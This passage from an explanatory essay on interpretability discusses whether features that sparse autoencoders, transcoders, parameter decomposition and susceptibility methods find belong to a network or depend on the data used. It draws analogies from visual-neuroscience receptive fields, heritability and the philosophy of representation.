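| The output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents to preserve predictions equally well. Many of its latents apparently describe variation in the activations that has little effect on the output. The SAE trained only on the output matched the original activations much worse at every later layer, so the concern about unusual routes was justified. Its individual features also varied with the seed. The second version stayed much closer to the original activations.

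*Transcoders* apply a similar idea to a single layer. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output through sparse latents, so each latent links a pattern in the input to a change the layer makes. If the layer ignores part of its input, representing that part does not improve the transcoder's predictions. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their random baselines on transcoders, so it remains open how transcoders would compare with them.

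Both methods discard what the network ignores, but they may not divide the rest the way the network does. If the network ignored v in the curve example, an end-to-end SAE would drop it, whereas an ordinary SAE would keep it. If the network uses both numbers, however, latents along the axes and latents pointing at the curve both reproduce the output perfectly on the data. The activity penalty is again lower for the second set (1.28 against 1.67), so the end-to-end SAE would have the same bias as the ordinary one. A transcoder for a layer that only rotates its input would have the same problem, because its target would also lie on a curve.

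The dataset still determines which features count as important. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* defines a functionally important feature as one that matters for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. Suppose a feature is relevant on a fraction p of the inputs, and omitting it raises the divergence on those inputs by an average of k. Ignoring the activity penalty, a latent for that feature reduces the loss by roughly pk. For an ordinary SAE, the corresponding reduction is p times the square of the feature's strength.

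This is an improvement for rare features with large effects, because k measures influence on the output. But a feature that matters on one token in 100,000 must still have 1,000 times the effect of one that matters on one token in 100 to have the same value. If a feature never matters in the dataset, p is zero and the feature has no value, even if the network would rely on it heavily on other data. This is one reason some researchers want to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

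## Can the dependence on a dataset be removed?

*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) surveys ways to find feature directions, and every method it covers depends on a sample of inputs that someone has to choose. Researchers can make that choice matter less by using broader data, keeping only the directions that several datasets share, or starting from the weights. They can also accept the dependence and measure it.

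### Broader data and wider dictionaries

If an SAE trained on one corpus misses the features of another, the obvious remedy is to train it on both. Suppose a mixture takes a share w_d of its tokens from dataset d. A dictionary's loss on the mixture is then

L_mix = Σ_d w_d L_d,

where L_d is its average loss on dataset d. Every mixture has such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Using all the available text weights each kind of text by how much of it people happened to collect. Taking equal amounts from each dataset makes the result depend on how someone divided the text. If they count ten programming languages as ten datasets, code gets ten times the weight it would have as one.

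The mixture weights affect which features get a latent. Suppose a dictionary trained on a mixture of code and chat has room for one more latent. Feature A is active on 1% of code tokens and never in chat, while feature B is active on 0.4% of chat tokens and never in code. If the two are equally strong, giving the latent to the more frequent one reduces the loss more, so A gets it when code makes up more than about 29% of the mixture, and otherwise B does.

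One could minimise the highest of the losses L_d instead of their weighted average. This removes the dependence on the weights, but not on the list of datasets. The dataset that is hardest to reconstruct then has the most influence, so adding one collection of garbled text could change many of the features.

A wider dictionary would have room for both A and B, but it can also split features that a smaller one already has. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a small language model. The number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. In one type of transcoder, 57% of the smaller dictionary's latents had more than one match in the larger one, so much of the extra width went into splitting existing features. A match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is lenient,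 but the pattern held for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

Hänni and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, keeps the directions it has already found when it has room for more. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows only positive combinations of features, isn't guaranteed to do this, and neither are SAEs, as the example of pets, dogs and cats showed. But singular value decomposition still depends on the dataset, because it chooses its directions by variance, which changes with the data.

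### Using the differences between datasets

Mixing datasets discards the record of which activation came from which. ICA can use that record, and it then works even for Gaussian sources.

Suppose the mixing matrix A is the same in every dataset, and the sources are uncorrelated within each one. The covariance matrix of the activations from dataset e is then

C_e = A D_e Aᵀ,

where D_e is a diagonal matrix of the sources' variances. Combining two datasets gives

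C₂C₁⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

The columns of A are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and each corresponding eigenvalue is the ratio of one source's variances in the two datasets. If no two ratios are equal, the columns are unique up to order, sign and scale.

We can try this on the earlier example of two sources whose directions are 60 degrees apart. They had equal variance in one dataset, and the first had four times the variance of the other in the second dataset. Principal component analysis found neither direction in either dataset. With the directions at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the matrices have these rows:

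| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1.25, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.75 |
| C₂ | 4.25, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.75 |
| C₂C₁⁻¹ | 4, −1.73 | 0, 1 |

The eigenvectors of the last matrix are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 4, and (0.5, 0.87), with eigenvalue 1. These are the two source directions. Variance alone was enough to find them because the sources' variances changed by different factors.

Two datasets aren't enough to test the assumption of a shared A, though. In n dimensions, two covariance matrices contain n² + n separate numbers, and the model has just as many unknowns once we fix the scale of each column. So for any two datasets, some A fits both, even if the network uses different directions in each. A third dataset adds n(n + 1)/2 numbers but only n unknowns, so there may be no A that fits all three.

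Real data never fit exactly, so *joint diagonalisation* searches for one change of basis that makes all the covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible. If large off-diagonal entries remain, either the datasets don't share an A or the sources are correlated in some of them. One can also include matrices built from fourth-order statistics, which have the same form when the sources are independent. These help separate non-Gaussian sources whose variances changed by the same factor.

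### Directions that recur

Joint diagonalisation finds directions that fit every dataset, but the datasets may have more in common than the network. Suppose a network has one direction for "this is a recipe" and another for "this lists ingredients". In every dataset, recipes list ingredients, and some other texts do as well. If t₁ is the strength of the recipe source and t₂ is an independent source for other lists, the two features have strengths t₁ and t₁ + t₂. The activation is

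t₁a₁ + (t₁ + t₂)a₂ = t₁(a₁ + a₂) + t₂a₂.

In every dataset, the method returns a₁ + a₂ and a₂, but never the recipe direction a₁. This result passes the three-dataset check no matter how much the variances of t₁ and t₂ differ between datasets. Only data containing recipes without ingredients would reveal a₁, the network's own direction. A few datasets that separate features that usually occur together are therefore more informative than many similar collections of web text.

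ICA can recover the same independent sources from an untrained layer, so directions can recur without any learning. One could check for this by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. If its directions are active on the same inputs as the trained network's, the pattern probably comes from the data.

For SAEs, the simplest version of this approach is to train one on each dataset and keep only the latents that have a match in all the others. This favours common features and discards specialised ones. It would discard the refusal latent in the chat SAE of Kissane and colleagues, which had no close equivalent in the web-text SAE, although people want to monitor features like it. The test also becomes stricter with each added dataset. If a real feature has an 80% chance of a match in each of five independent comparisons, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

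### Layers that need no inputs

Some layers have weights simple enough to analyse without running the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) mentions work by Pearce and colleagues on *bilinear layers*, whose mathematical form makes them easy to decompose even though they are not linear. Such a layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

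We can choose an output direction c, such as the one that raises the score of a particular answer, and ask how the input affects the output along it. If w_k and v_k are the k-th rows of W and V, written as columns, then

c · g(x) = xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σ_k c_k (w_k v_kᵀ + v_k w_kᵀ).

Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and

c · g(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)².

For example, if the output is the product x₁x₂, we can find the eigenvectors without a dataset. They are the two diagonals, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The layer computes the product by subtracting the square of one diagonal coordinate from the square of the other and halving the result.

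This avoids the error in the earlier example, where an SAE favoured latents pointing at a curve that the network did not use. If a layer receives u and v and computes 2u² + v², its eigenvectors are the u and v axes even if all the data lies on a curve.

But eigenvectors can be ambiguous too. If the layer computes u² + v², Q is the identity matrix, and any pair of perpendicular axes is a valid answer. This is the same rotational symmetry as before, but now in the weights. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular. If an output is the sum of the squares of two features 60 degrees apart, Q equals C₁ above. One eigenvector lies halfway between the features and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither matches a feature.

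Inputs are still needed to find out which eigenvectors matter, because an eigenvector's average contribution is its eigenvalue λᵢ multiplied by the average of (qᵢ · x)² over the inputs. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 10 contributes only 0.1 if that average is 0.01, while one with an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 1 if the average is 1. In a first layer that takes pixels as input, each eigenvector can be viewed as an image, but in later layers it is a direction in activation space, and learning what it means requires running the network on inputs.

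The method also has a narrow scope. Two bilinear layers in a row compute a fourth-degree function, which has no equally simple set of eigenvectors. Many current language models use a related layer that applies another nonlinear function to one of the two factors before multiplying them, so the formula does not hold for that layer.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* applies to ordinary networks. It treats the network's weights as a sum of simpler parts and tries to find parts that the network uses separately. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three criteria:

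- *Faithfulness* means that the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality* means that the network needs as few components as possible for any one input in the training dataset.
- *Simplicity* means that each component involves few weight matrices and has low rank in each.

The original attribution-based method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, estimates how much each component affects the output for a given input. It adds up the k most important components and runs the network again with only their sum as its weights. Training adjusts the components so that this second run gives the original output, while a penalty on each component's size in each weight matrix keeps its rank low.

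*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* pursues the same criteria in a way that scales better. It writes a weight matrix as

W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ,

where each *subcomponent* uᵢvᵢᵀ reads the input along vᵢ and writes to the output along uᵢ, and Δ is whatever remains. A second network predicts an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on each input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between gᵢ and 1, runs the network with the changed weights, and penalises any change in its output. An importance of zero therefore amounts to a claim that one can remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without affecting the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds a version of this penalty in which each multiplier is exactly gᵢ, because the random numbers make training noisy.

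Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They used both random multipliers and ones chosen to damage the output as much as possible. They divided the model's 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert between tokens and vectors) into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use and 205 were needed for a typical token.

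Many of these subcomponents have a clear role. One is active on "it", and another on punctuation and line breaks. In the second layer, two subcomponents together direct attention to the preceding tokens. They are spread over several attention heads, and removing their interaction ended this behaviour in all of those heads. Researchers who treat each head as a unit could miss this shared mechanism.

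Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the drop in performance is considerable. The claim that the other subcomponents are irrelevant is also only partly true. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove them, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40 after 320. They don't expect complete robustness, but they consider their decomposition not robust enough.

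### Why the data come back in

The components must sum to the weights, but that alone doesn't determine how to divide the weights. For example, if a layer passes a two-dimensional input on unchanged, its weight matrix is the identity. The identity is the sum of one subcomponent for each coordinate axis, e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, but also of one for each diagonal, d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ.

If each input lies on a single coordinate axis, the first division needs one subcomponent per input and the second needs two. If every active input lies on a diagonal, as it did when our two sparse sources were always active together, the second division needs only one. Minimality therefore selects different subcomponents for the two datasets, although the weights are the same. Testing harmful combinations of removals doesn't prevent this basis shift in the weights, because the subcomponent for one diagonal contributes nothing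 to an input on the other.

The tests do prevent another kind of dependence. Suppose the inputs lie along three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. An SAE can give each direction its own latent. If a decomposition gave each direction its own subcomponent, dᵢdᵢᵀ, each input would pass correctly through its own subcomponent alone. But with all three subcomponents present, the output would be 1.5 times as long as it should be. The method requires the output to be right in both cases, so it rejects this decomposition.

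The results fit this reasoning. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by one count. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest. So the method seems to avoid splitting features more finely as the dictionary grows. Such splitting is one way an SAE's dictionary can depend on its data.

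Agreement between decompositions from different random seeds was less encouraging. For each vector in one decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues found the vector in another with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities.

| What they compared between seeds | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents' reading directions | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents' writing directions | 0.48 |
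| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

The similarity of two whole subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so 0.28 is about what we would expect from the first two rows. But the usual kind of transcoder is clearly more consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, even a fixed dataset would not determine the components.

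The data also determine which components count as in use. A subcomponent that handles Korean would have an importance near zero on every token of an English corpus. Faithfulness would still require its weights to appear somewhere in the sum, but nothing would favour keeping them separate from other unused weights. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data, which would take less compute and recover only the parts relevant to that subset.

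Parameter decomposition has an advantage over SAEs regardless of which dataset is used to find the components. Its components use the network's own architecture and together account for all of its weights, so researchers can test directly on a new dataset whether the same few components still reproduce the network's output. If they don't, the original data gave an incomplete or misleading decomposition.

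### The derivative with respect to the data

The remaining approach measures the dependence. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow the *susceptibility* from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. In their version, the data distribution replaces the field.

Suppose a network trained on a distribution q, and we replace a small share h of it with another distribution q′, such as computer code. If L and L′ are the network's losses on q and q′, its loss on the mixture is

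L_h(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w).

Instead of training again from the start, the method considers many possible weights w near the trained ones, w*. It gives each a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_h(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Weights with a low loss on the mixture are more probable. The constant nβ controls how strongly the loss counts, and γ controls how close the weights stay to w*. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let ⟨φ⟩_h be its average under these probabilities. The susceptibility of φ is

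χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh at h = 0.

Increasing h lowers the probability of weights that do worse on q′ than on q and raises the probability of weights that do better. Carrying out the differentiation gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

The covariance is over weights sampled with the original data, so no retraining is necessary.

A network with a single weight w shows how this works. Let L be w²/2, L′ be (w − 1)²/2, and φ be w. Since L′ − L = ½ − w, the susceptibility is the variance of w, which is 1/(nβ + γ). With nβ = 10 and γ = 0, the susceptibility is 0.1, and replacing 1% of the data moves the average weight by 0.01. Raising γ to 10 halves both numbers. The result therefore depends on γ, which the researcher chooses, as well as on the network and the data.

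### Susceptibilities in language models

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. For each head, φ was the increase in the overall loss when only that head's weights varied. They calculated each head's susceptibility to individual tokens in context, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and then subtracted the head's average. A negative result suggests that the head helps to predict the token, while a positive one suggests that it makes the token less likely.

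They arranged the values in a table of tokens and heads and applied principal component analysis to each layer. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was similar for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component had one sign for all the heads that earlier work had identified as the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the opposite sign for the other heads.

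This component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but the same division appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained with different seeds, which suggests it was not a coincidence. The method grouped the heads correctly without any information about what they do.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, including one for exponents in mathematical expressions and one for commas in lists of email addresses. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

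Their theory separates the contributions of the data and the network. It writes a token's susceptibilities, apart from a constant, as

Σ_α,β s_αβ χ_αβ,

where s_αβ measures how far a pair of patterns in the data accounts for this token following its context, and χ_αβ is the network's response to that pair. The first factor depends only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore get similar susceptibilities in any network, provided that it responds to the pattern at all. Unfortunately, nobody can calculate the two factors separately for real text, because this would require the true probability of every continuation.

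About half of the clusters matched an SAE feature from a larger Pythia model. Gordon and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods recover similar structure. The matches give some support for this, since the methods work very differently. But both networks were trained on the Pile, so the agreement could partly come from patterns in the text, as it could for directions that recur across datasets.

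Retraining provides a stronger test. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to emphasise in the training data of the 3-million-parameter model. Giving more weight to tokens linked to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also studied a bracket-matching task that a network can solve perfectly on the training data by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. Changing how much weight training gave to the examples with the largest difference in susceptibility changed how many networks learned each solution.

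*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar prediction for a model that generates grids of occupied and empty sites with a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn about such paths more easily from sparsely occupied grids, and retraining confirmed this. These experiments are small and controlled, but they show that susceptibilities can be used to predict what a network will learn from different data.

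The sampling is the weakest part of the method. Baker and colleagues say the effect of its settings is poorly understood, and Hitchcock and colleagues didn't test it systematically. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that sampling the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the weights close enough to their original values to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that restriction and gave no information about the loss.

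Ji and colleagues estimated a different quantity, but susceptibilities in language models rely on the same kind of sampling, so the results for larger models may describe a wider region of weights than "near the trained ones" suggests. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem in their own measurements by accepting only samples that preserved the predictions.

### Retraining a network and refitting a dictionary

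A susceptibility measures how a trained network would change if its training data changed. It doesn't measure how an SAE's dictionary would change if the analysis data changed. Training another SAE leaves the network's weights fixed. If the weights can't vary, every covariance over them is zero, so every susceptibility would be zero too, even though the dictionary could change completely.

One could define a similar derivative for the dictionary. Let θ be the SAE's parameters, and suppose they minimise its loss on the original activations. If we replace a small share h of the activations with ones from a new dataset, the best parameters change at the rate

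dθ/dh = −H⁻¹∇L_new(θ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the original loss and ∇L_new is the gradient of the loss on the new activations. This assumes that the minimum is unique nearby and moves smoothly. The network doesn't change at all, so this derivative would measure a basis shift directly.

However, any derivative describes only small changes. In the earlier example of two domains whose axes differ by 20 degrees, the best axes initially turn by about 0.14 degrees for each percentage point of data from the second domain. This rate predicts a turn of 2.8 degrees at a 20% share, close to the true 3.3 degrees. When the axes differ by 45 degrees, the derivative is zero for any share below one half, so it does not predict the 45-degree jump in the best axes at one half.

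## Do the features belong to the network or to the network and a distribution together?

Two people can agree on how much a dictionary changes with the data and still disagree about what its features belong to. Someone who believes a network has one true set of features can treat the changes as measurement errors, while someone who believes features exist only relative to a set of inputs can treat them as changes in the features themselves. They could agree on every other experimental result too, so their disagreement must be about what it means for features to depend on data.

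### Three claims about dependence

The phrase "features depend on the data" can express three different claims:

- *Visibility*: researchers need data to see a network's features.
- *Selection*: the data determine which of the network's features a method finds.
- *Relativity*: there is no fact about which features a network has until someone specifies a distribution of inputs.

The experiments so far support the idea that the data affects which features are visible and which ones an SAE selects. A corpus without Arabic can't reveal a feature for Arabic script, and an SAE trained on chat had a latent close to the refusal direction, while an SAE trained on web text had no such latent.

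Neither of these implies that features are relative to a dataset. An astronomer's location determines which stars are visible, but not which stars exist. The Southern Cross, for example, exists even though it never rises in Norway. To say that a dataset selects features even assumes that they exist independently of it, because a dataset can only select among features the network already has.

Whether a star is above the horizon, however, depends on the place and time. The question is whether being a feature is more like being a star or more like being above the horizon.

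### A fixed function with a changing weight

A small example contains both kinds of fact. Suppose a unit computes

y = x₁(1 + x₂),

where x₁ has mean zero and is independent of x₂. If we summarise the unit by the linear formula that best predicts y, the weight on x₁ is

E[x₁y] / E[x₁²] = E[x₁²(1 + x₂)] / E[x₁²] = 1 + E[x₂].

The last step uses the independence of x₁ and x₂. The best weight on x₂ is zero because x₁ is positive and negative in equal measure at every value of x₂. The table assumes that x₂ has a variance of one.

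| Mean of x₂ | Best weight on x₁ | Best weight on x₂ | Variance in y explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 90% |

The weight on x₁ triples even though the function doesn't depend on the dataset and always gives the same y for the same inputs. The weight does depend on the dataset, because it has no value until the mean of x₂ is specified.

Visibility also holds in this example. If x₂ always equals 2, then y is exactly 3x₁, and no one could tell from the data that x₂ matters.

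The dependence disappears if we add the product x₁x₂ to the formula as a third term. The best fit is then y = x₁ + x₁x₂ in every dataset where both inputs vary. The weight changed only because a linear formula was too simple for the function. Similarly, a feature that changes with the data might stop changing if we used a better model of the same network.

### Receptive fields that change with the stimuli

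Neuroscientists have faced this problem in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They describe a V1 neuron by its *receptive field*, which they often estimate as a filter, a set of weights on the points of an image. The filter is supposed to describe the neuron, but they have to estimate it from the neuron's responses to some set of images.

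David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing them two stimuli, one with the statistics of natural vision and one made of rapidly changing gratings (striped patterns). They fitted a separate model to each neuron's responses to each stimulus, then used both models to predict its responses to new natural images. The models fitted to the natural stimulus were more than twice as accurate on average, and were more accurate for over 75% of the neurons.

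One possible explanation is that the neuron is a fixed nonlinear function that the model describes too simply, as in the example of y. The other is that the neuron adapts to its inputs, so that the function itself changes. A trained network can't adapt by changing its weights during an analysis, but earlier text can change how it processes later text.

For one kind of neuron, the estimated direction shouldn't change much. Suppose the response is r = N(w · x), where x is the image, w is a single filter and N is any smooth nonlinear function. If the images are Gaussian with covariance C, then

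Cov(x, r) = C w · E[N′(w · x)].

Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives a multiple of w. As long as the average slope of N isn't zero, changing the mean or covariance of the images can change the estimated filter's length but not its direction. If the direction does change, the images aren't Gaussian or the neuron responds to more than one pattern.

Sharpee and Victor (2009), in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, call such estimates *apparent* receptive fields. They compared estimates from two sets of images with the same means and pairwise correlations, one of which contained more elongated contours. Covariance therefore couldn't explain any difference between the estimates, just as it couldn't distinguish the Gaussian cloud of activations from the sparse one. In an experiment with stimuli of this kind, the apparent receptive field changed shape significantly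 in 28 of 51 neurons.

Sharpee and Victor found that the parts of receptive fields that covered more of the image changed more. Parts with opposite signs on either side of a centre line changed consistently across neurons, while parts that were mirror images across that line did not. They infer from this pattern that context changes the strength of signals generated within the cortex. If so, a stable mechanism produces the changing estimates, and a single description of it might cover all stimuli.

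### More filters or different filters

Changing the stimuli can reveal filters that a neuron already had. In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) showed cats white Gaussian noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast. Using a model that allowed several filters per neuron, they found about twice as many filters with natural scenes as with noise. The neurons also fired more often in response to natural scenes, but this did not account for the difference. The more likely reason is that certain patterns reach much higher contrasts in natural scenes than in noise.

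A comparison with equal variances shows how large this effect can be. In Gaussian noise, the strength of a given pattern exceeds four standard deviations in either direction about once in 16,000 images. If the pattern instead appears in only 1% of images, with a fixed strength that can be positive or negative, it reaches ten standard deviations whenever it appears. A neuron that responds only beyond four standard deviations would almost never respond to the noise and would respond to 1% of the images in the second case. This difference is due to visibility and doesn't require the neuron to change. But Almasi and colleagues conclude that neurons in V1 also adapt to the statistics of what they see.

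Two laboratories could also describe the same neuron differently, without either being mistaken, because they used different stimuli. Among earlier studies of colour-responsive neurons in macaque V1, those using dense noise had found elongated receptive fields with several subregions, while those using sparse noise had found rounder blobs. Yeh (2017), in *Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1*, measured 206 units with both gratings and sparse noise. The receptive fields were more elongated and had more subregions when measured with gratings.

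Better models seem to reduce the dependence on stimuli. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* tested models that predict V1 responses from the features of an image-recognition network. It reports that models trained on one type of image generally predicted responses to the other types well. The types were natural images and synthetic textures based on them, so the change between types was milder than the change from gratings to natural vision. Still, we would expect this result if part of the dependence came from models that were too simple.

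Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) propose in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that we know what the visual system does once we can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. By this standard, the complete response function belongs to the neuron, but an apparent receptive field also depends on the images used to measure it.

A receptive-field model predicts a neuron's response to an input, so a flexible enough model with enough data can approach the neuron's true function. An ordinary SAE, by contrast, has no response to predict, so a more flexible one wouldn't necessarily come closer to what the network computes from the activations.

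### Heritability

In genetics, *heritability* is another measure that changes with the population while the underlying mechanism stays the same. It is the share of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences account for. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this share describes a particular population in a particular range of environments. It doesn't describe how genes and environments jointly produce the trait. Describing that requires the *norm of reaction*, a function that gives the trait for every genotype in every environment.

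The function y = x₁(1 + x₂) can serve as a norm of reaction if x₁ is a genetic score, x₂ describes the environment and y is the trait. The share of the trait's variance that the genetic score explains rises from 50% to 90% as the average environment changes, even though the genes work in the same way throughout. The environment explains none of the variance on its own, because the trait averages zero in every environment, but it determines how strongly the genes affect the trait.

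Heritability depends on the population being measured, so a heritability of 90% isn't a fact about the genes alone. It is still objective, since two geneticists who measure the same population properly should get the same number. Features could likewise be relative to a distribution and still be objective.

### The case for features of the network

A trained network's weights define an output for every possible input. Critics who distinguish features of the activations from features of the model therefore hold that a network has a definite set of features, whatever data people use to find them. On this view, if two datasets yield different features, at least one of the analyses has missed or misdescribed some of them.

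These critics also suggest that a network's true features could be the ones that make the whole graph of its computation as simple as possible. In this graph, each node is a feature, and an edge runs from one feature to another that it helps to compute. Two features that occur together in the data wouldn't need to share a node if the network processes them separately.

The computation can single out axes without any statistics. Suppose that later layers compute

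f(u, v) = g(u) + h(v).

In axes rotated by an angle θ, the mixed second derivative of f is

sin θ cos θ · (h″(v) − g″(u)).

If f were also a sum of separate functions along the rotated axes, this would be zero everywhere. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, h″(v) would then have to equal g″(u) for every u and v, so both would have to be the same constant. That makes f a multiple of u² + v², plus linear and constant terms. For every other smooth function of this form, only the original axes separate the computation.

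This argument closely resembles the identifiability proof for ICA, with the network's output in place of the log-density and functions such as u² + v² in place of the Gaussian as the ambiguous case. Unlike the ICA proof, it uses no distribution, so the axes belong to the function itself.

Real outputs rarely split into separate sums, and a network can compute a definite function without having a definite list of features. We can run an artificial network on any input and read off every activation, which already meets the standard that Carandini and colleagues set for the visual system. But researchers look for features to get a description they can understand, and one function may have many descriptions.

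Some of what a network does may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula written in a spreadsheet cell, from *tacit* ones, which exist only in how a system tends to behave. A chess program might always move its knights legally without any internal state that represents the rule. If a network followed a rule in this way, a complete list of its features would omit something it can do.

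### The case for features of a network on a distribution

The proof above compares derivatives at every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Suppose instead that later layers compute ReLU(u) + ReLU(v), which equals u + v when both numbers are positive. If both are positive on every input in a dataset, the output depends only on their sum, so the direction (1, 1) fully describes how the network uses them on that dataset. The output depends on u and v separately if their signs vary.

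The two ReLU functions are present in both cases, so one could argue that the features belong to the network alone. But a large network has an enormous number of ReLU bends, and realistic inputs may never reach many of them. Nothing in training pushed the network's behaviour there to be orderly. A description that had to fit every possible input might consist mostly of details about behaviour that never occurs in practice.

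Superposition gives a stronger reason to include the distribution. In the simplest example, two features with strengths s₁ and s₂ share one dimension, and the activation is s₁ − s₂. If the features never occur together, an activation of 3 means that the first has a strength of 3 and the second is absent. If they often occur together, it could also mean strengths of 5 and 2, and no later layer can recover the two strengths from the activation alone. Whether a network represents more features than it has dimensions therefore depends partly on the distribution of its inputs.

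On inputs where both features are common, even a researcher with perfect access to the activation and the weights couldn't recover the strengths of the two features, because they don't contain that information. This differs from a dataset failing to reveal a feature.

The dataset-level concepts in BERT may be another example, since their directions represent those concepts only within one region of the activation space. Such a direction would have a definite meaning only once someone specified the type of text.

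### Whether the training distribution is special

If features are relative to a distribution, the training distribution is an obvious candidate. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on that distribution, and susceptibilities estimate how the weights would respond if it changed. The corpus used to analyze the network, by contrast, has no effect on the network.

Some philosophers use a similar idea to explain how internal states represent things. On *teleosemantic* theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. The usual example is the frog, which snaps at small dark moving objects. In a laboratory where all such objects are pellets, only pellets would trigger the frog's detector. It still wouldn't be a pellet detector, because it evolved by helping earlier frogs catch flies. Similarly, a network's feature for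 song titles would still be a feature for song titles on a corpus where only dates activated it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine exactly what the frog represents. Where frogs evolved, nearly all small dark moving objects were flies, so a detector for either would have helped them equally. Training has the same limitation. If all recipes in the training distribution list ingredients, and nothing else does, training can't favour either a "recipe" feature or an "ingredients" feature over the other.

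Language models also don't have a single training distribution. A chat model may learn from web text, then from example conversations, then from rewards for its own outputs. Someone would have to decide how much each stage counts, which brings back the problem of choosing mixture weights. A network with random weights has no training distribution, yet SAEs find latents in it that are easy to describe. A defender of teleosemantics could accept this and say those latents don't represent anything for the network.

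The practical objection is that once a network's weights are known, its training history adds nothing to predictions of its outputs. Two networks with identical weights give identical outputs for the same input, even if one learned from web text and the other got its weights by chance. The training distribution is useful for explaining why a network learned a feature, but someone monitoring a deployed model needs features that work on the inputs it will receive.

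### The case for features of the world

The visible structure may also come from what the text is about. Languages, topics and animals exist outside any network, and any system that predicts text well might have to keep track of them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a precise form. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different hidden variables. Two conditions on a hidden variable Λ matter:

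- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either part, and once we know the temperature, the details of one part provide no information about the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

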